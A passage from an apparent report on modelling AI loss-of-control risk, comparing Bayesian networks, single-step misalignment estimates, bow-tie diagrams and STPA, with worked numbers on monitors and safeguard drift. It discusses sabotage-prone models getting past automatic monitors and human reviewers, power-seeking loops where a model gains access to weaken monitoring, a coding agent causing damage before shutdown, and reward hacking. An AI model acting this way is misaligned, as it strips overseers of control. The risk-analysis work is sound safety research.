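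Networks can also handle shared causes. Suppose sabotage-prone models have to get past an automatic monitor and a human reviewer, and on average they get past each one 10 percent of the time. If the two results are independent, they get past both 1 percent of the time. But suppose one model in ten is highly capable and gets past each check 90 percent of the time, while the others succeed only about 1 percent of the time. The average for each check is still 10 percent, but the chance of getting past both is about 8 percent. A network with a "capability" factor pointing to both checks would account for this. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume independence, although a model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others.

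These networks need a lot of probabilities. An event that depends on five yes-or-no factors requires 32, and one that depends on ten requires 1,024. Experts would probably have to supply all of them. Standard networks also can't include loops. Power-seeking could easily involve one, in which a model gains access, uses it to weaken the monitoring and then gains more access, and an analyst couldn't represent that directly.

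A network would suit the parts of the problem where several faults or failed safeguards share a cause, but the evidence may not support one for a first estimate. Even Murray and colleagues left some links out of their network, such as the likelihood that a more effective method would attract more attackers.

### A single misalignment step

Other models treat misalignment as one yes-or-no step. The best-known example is Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, which breaks the risk of existential catastrophe into six propositions, each conditional on the ones before, and multiplies their probabilities.

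Touzet and colleagues describe a similar picture, the bow-tie diagram, which has causes on the left, a critical event in the middle and consequences on the right. In their example, the critical event is humans losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. A scheme with four damage categories corresponds to a diagram with four critical events, one for each category.

A single-step estimate for the example multiplies the number of misaligned deployments (51.2 a year) by the average chance that each causes permanent loss of control, about 6.5 in a million. The result is the same 0.00033 a year. This method gives wrong answers when the mix of deployments changes. Suppose developers halve the number of sycophantic deployments to ten a year, while power-seeking deployments double to 0.4. The total falls to 41.4, so an analyst using the old average would report a 19 percent drop in risk, when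 the true risk had risen by 60 percent.

Carlsmith's version avoids much of this, because it concerns only power-seeking and would not count a flattering chatbot as misaligned. A single step also has fewer inputs to get wrong. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the extra complexity was justified when the data are so poor. Their objection is reasonable if the only question is how large the total risk is. But someone choosing between cutting a model's permissions and retraining a chatbot needs the categories, since the single average would be the same for both.

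### When nothing breaks

All of these approaches treat harm as the end of a sequence of events. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) assumes that accidents also come from parts that interact badly. An analyst lists the losses to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the system as a set of controllers, which may be people or machines, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive, and asks how each command could become unsafe, for example by coming too late.

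Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, argue that a system containing AI can become dangerous even when every part behaves as its designers intended. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company reconstructed from public documents. In one of their cases, the safety team correctly decides to shut the agent down, but the order comes after the agent has done the damage, perhaps because the alert sat in a queue or the approval procedure took too long. A fault tree would not identify the cause because no component failed.

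They also used a related method to study how ordinary work can weaken safeguards. Over several months, managers grant exceptions to the permission rules, drop alerts that have never caught anything, and keep the same review rules while agents write more code. Each decision is reasonable, but because one set of policies governs all the safeguards, they weaken together.

Drift can change an estimate greatly. Suppose four safeguards each miss 10 percent of problems, and their misses are independent. One problem in 10,000 then gets past all four. If drift raises each miss rate to 50 percent, one in 16 does, which is 625 times as many. An upgrade can have a similar effect at once, because the monitors were set up for the old model.

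An analyst could partly meet this objection by recording the condition of the safeguards as an attribute of each deployment and updating it after every upgrade. The category would then describe the weakened state, however gradually it came about, as Surry's codes do for a reactor. Gradual decline would still make it unclear when a deployment changes category, so the analyst could check at fixed intervals whether staff can still stop the model and undo what it has done.

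STPA can't replace the calculation, because it produces a list of dangers without probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the dangers they listed, since they had no data on how often these occur, and warned that other analysts would probably produce a different list. STPA is also weakest where the example's risk is concentrated. Barrett and colleagues do not try to cover alignment, and the method that Carlucci and colleagues used to study drift assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the safeguards, as a saboteur would.

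STPA would therefore be most useful before the calculation, for finding attributes that the categories lack. For example, the study of the coding agent would add the time between an alert and a shutdown.

### Questions the workshop left open

In their 2026 paper on the workshop, Jackson and colleagues list problems that remain unsolved for every kind of AI risk model. They focused mainly on cyberattacks, some forms of loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but most of the problems would apply to damage categories too.

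Researchers have not agreed on which model structure suits which risk. If one team uses an event tree and another uses a Bayesian network, their results are hard to compare. The workshop's participants leaned toward keeping several models and comparing them, as weather forecasters do. Agreement between models with different assumptions would make the result more credible, and disagreement would show which assumptions matter most. How to combine models that disagree is still an open question.

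A total like 0.012 may also be only a lower bound on the risk if the model covers only the scenarios its builders thought of. A lower bound can be enough to decide which precaution to take first, but regulators need an upper bound to enforce a limit. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. A lower bound of one national-scale harm in 83 years could not show that AI deployments met any such limit.

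The hardest problem is validation. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but the disasters in AI risk models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model. For damage categories, researchers could train AI models to reward-hack in a sealed environment, give some few permissions and others many, and compare the damage. This would test whether permissions matter as much as the split assumes, but not whether either group could cause national-scale harm.

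Participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally preferred to update after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, rather than only on a fixed schedule. There is also no agreement on who should do the work. Some participants wanted AI developers to build the basic risk models and outsiders to challenge those models with independent information. They thought no organization should advise a developer and later audit it. Many developers might hesitate to reveal a danger they have not yet fixed unless they had some protection from lawsuits.
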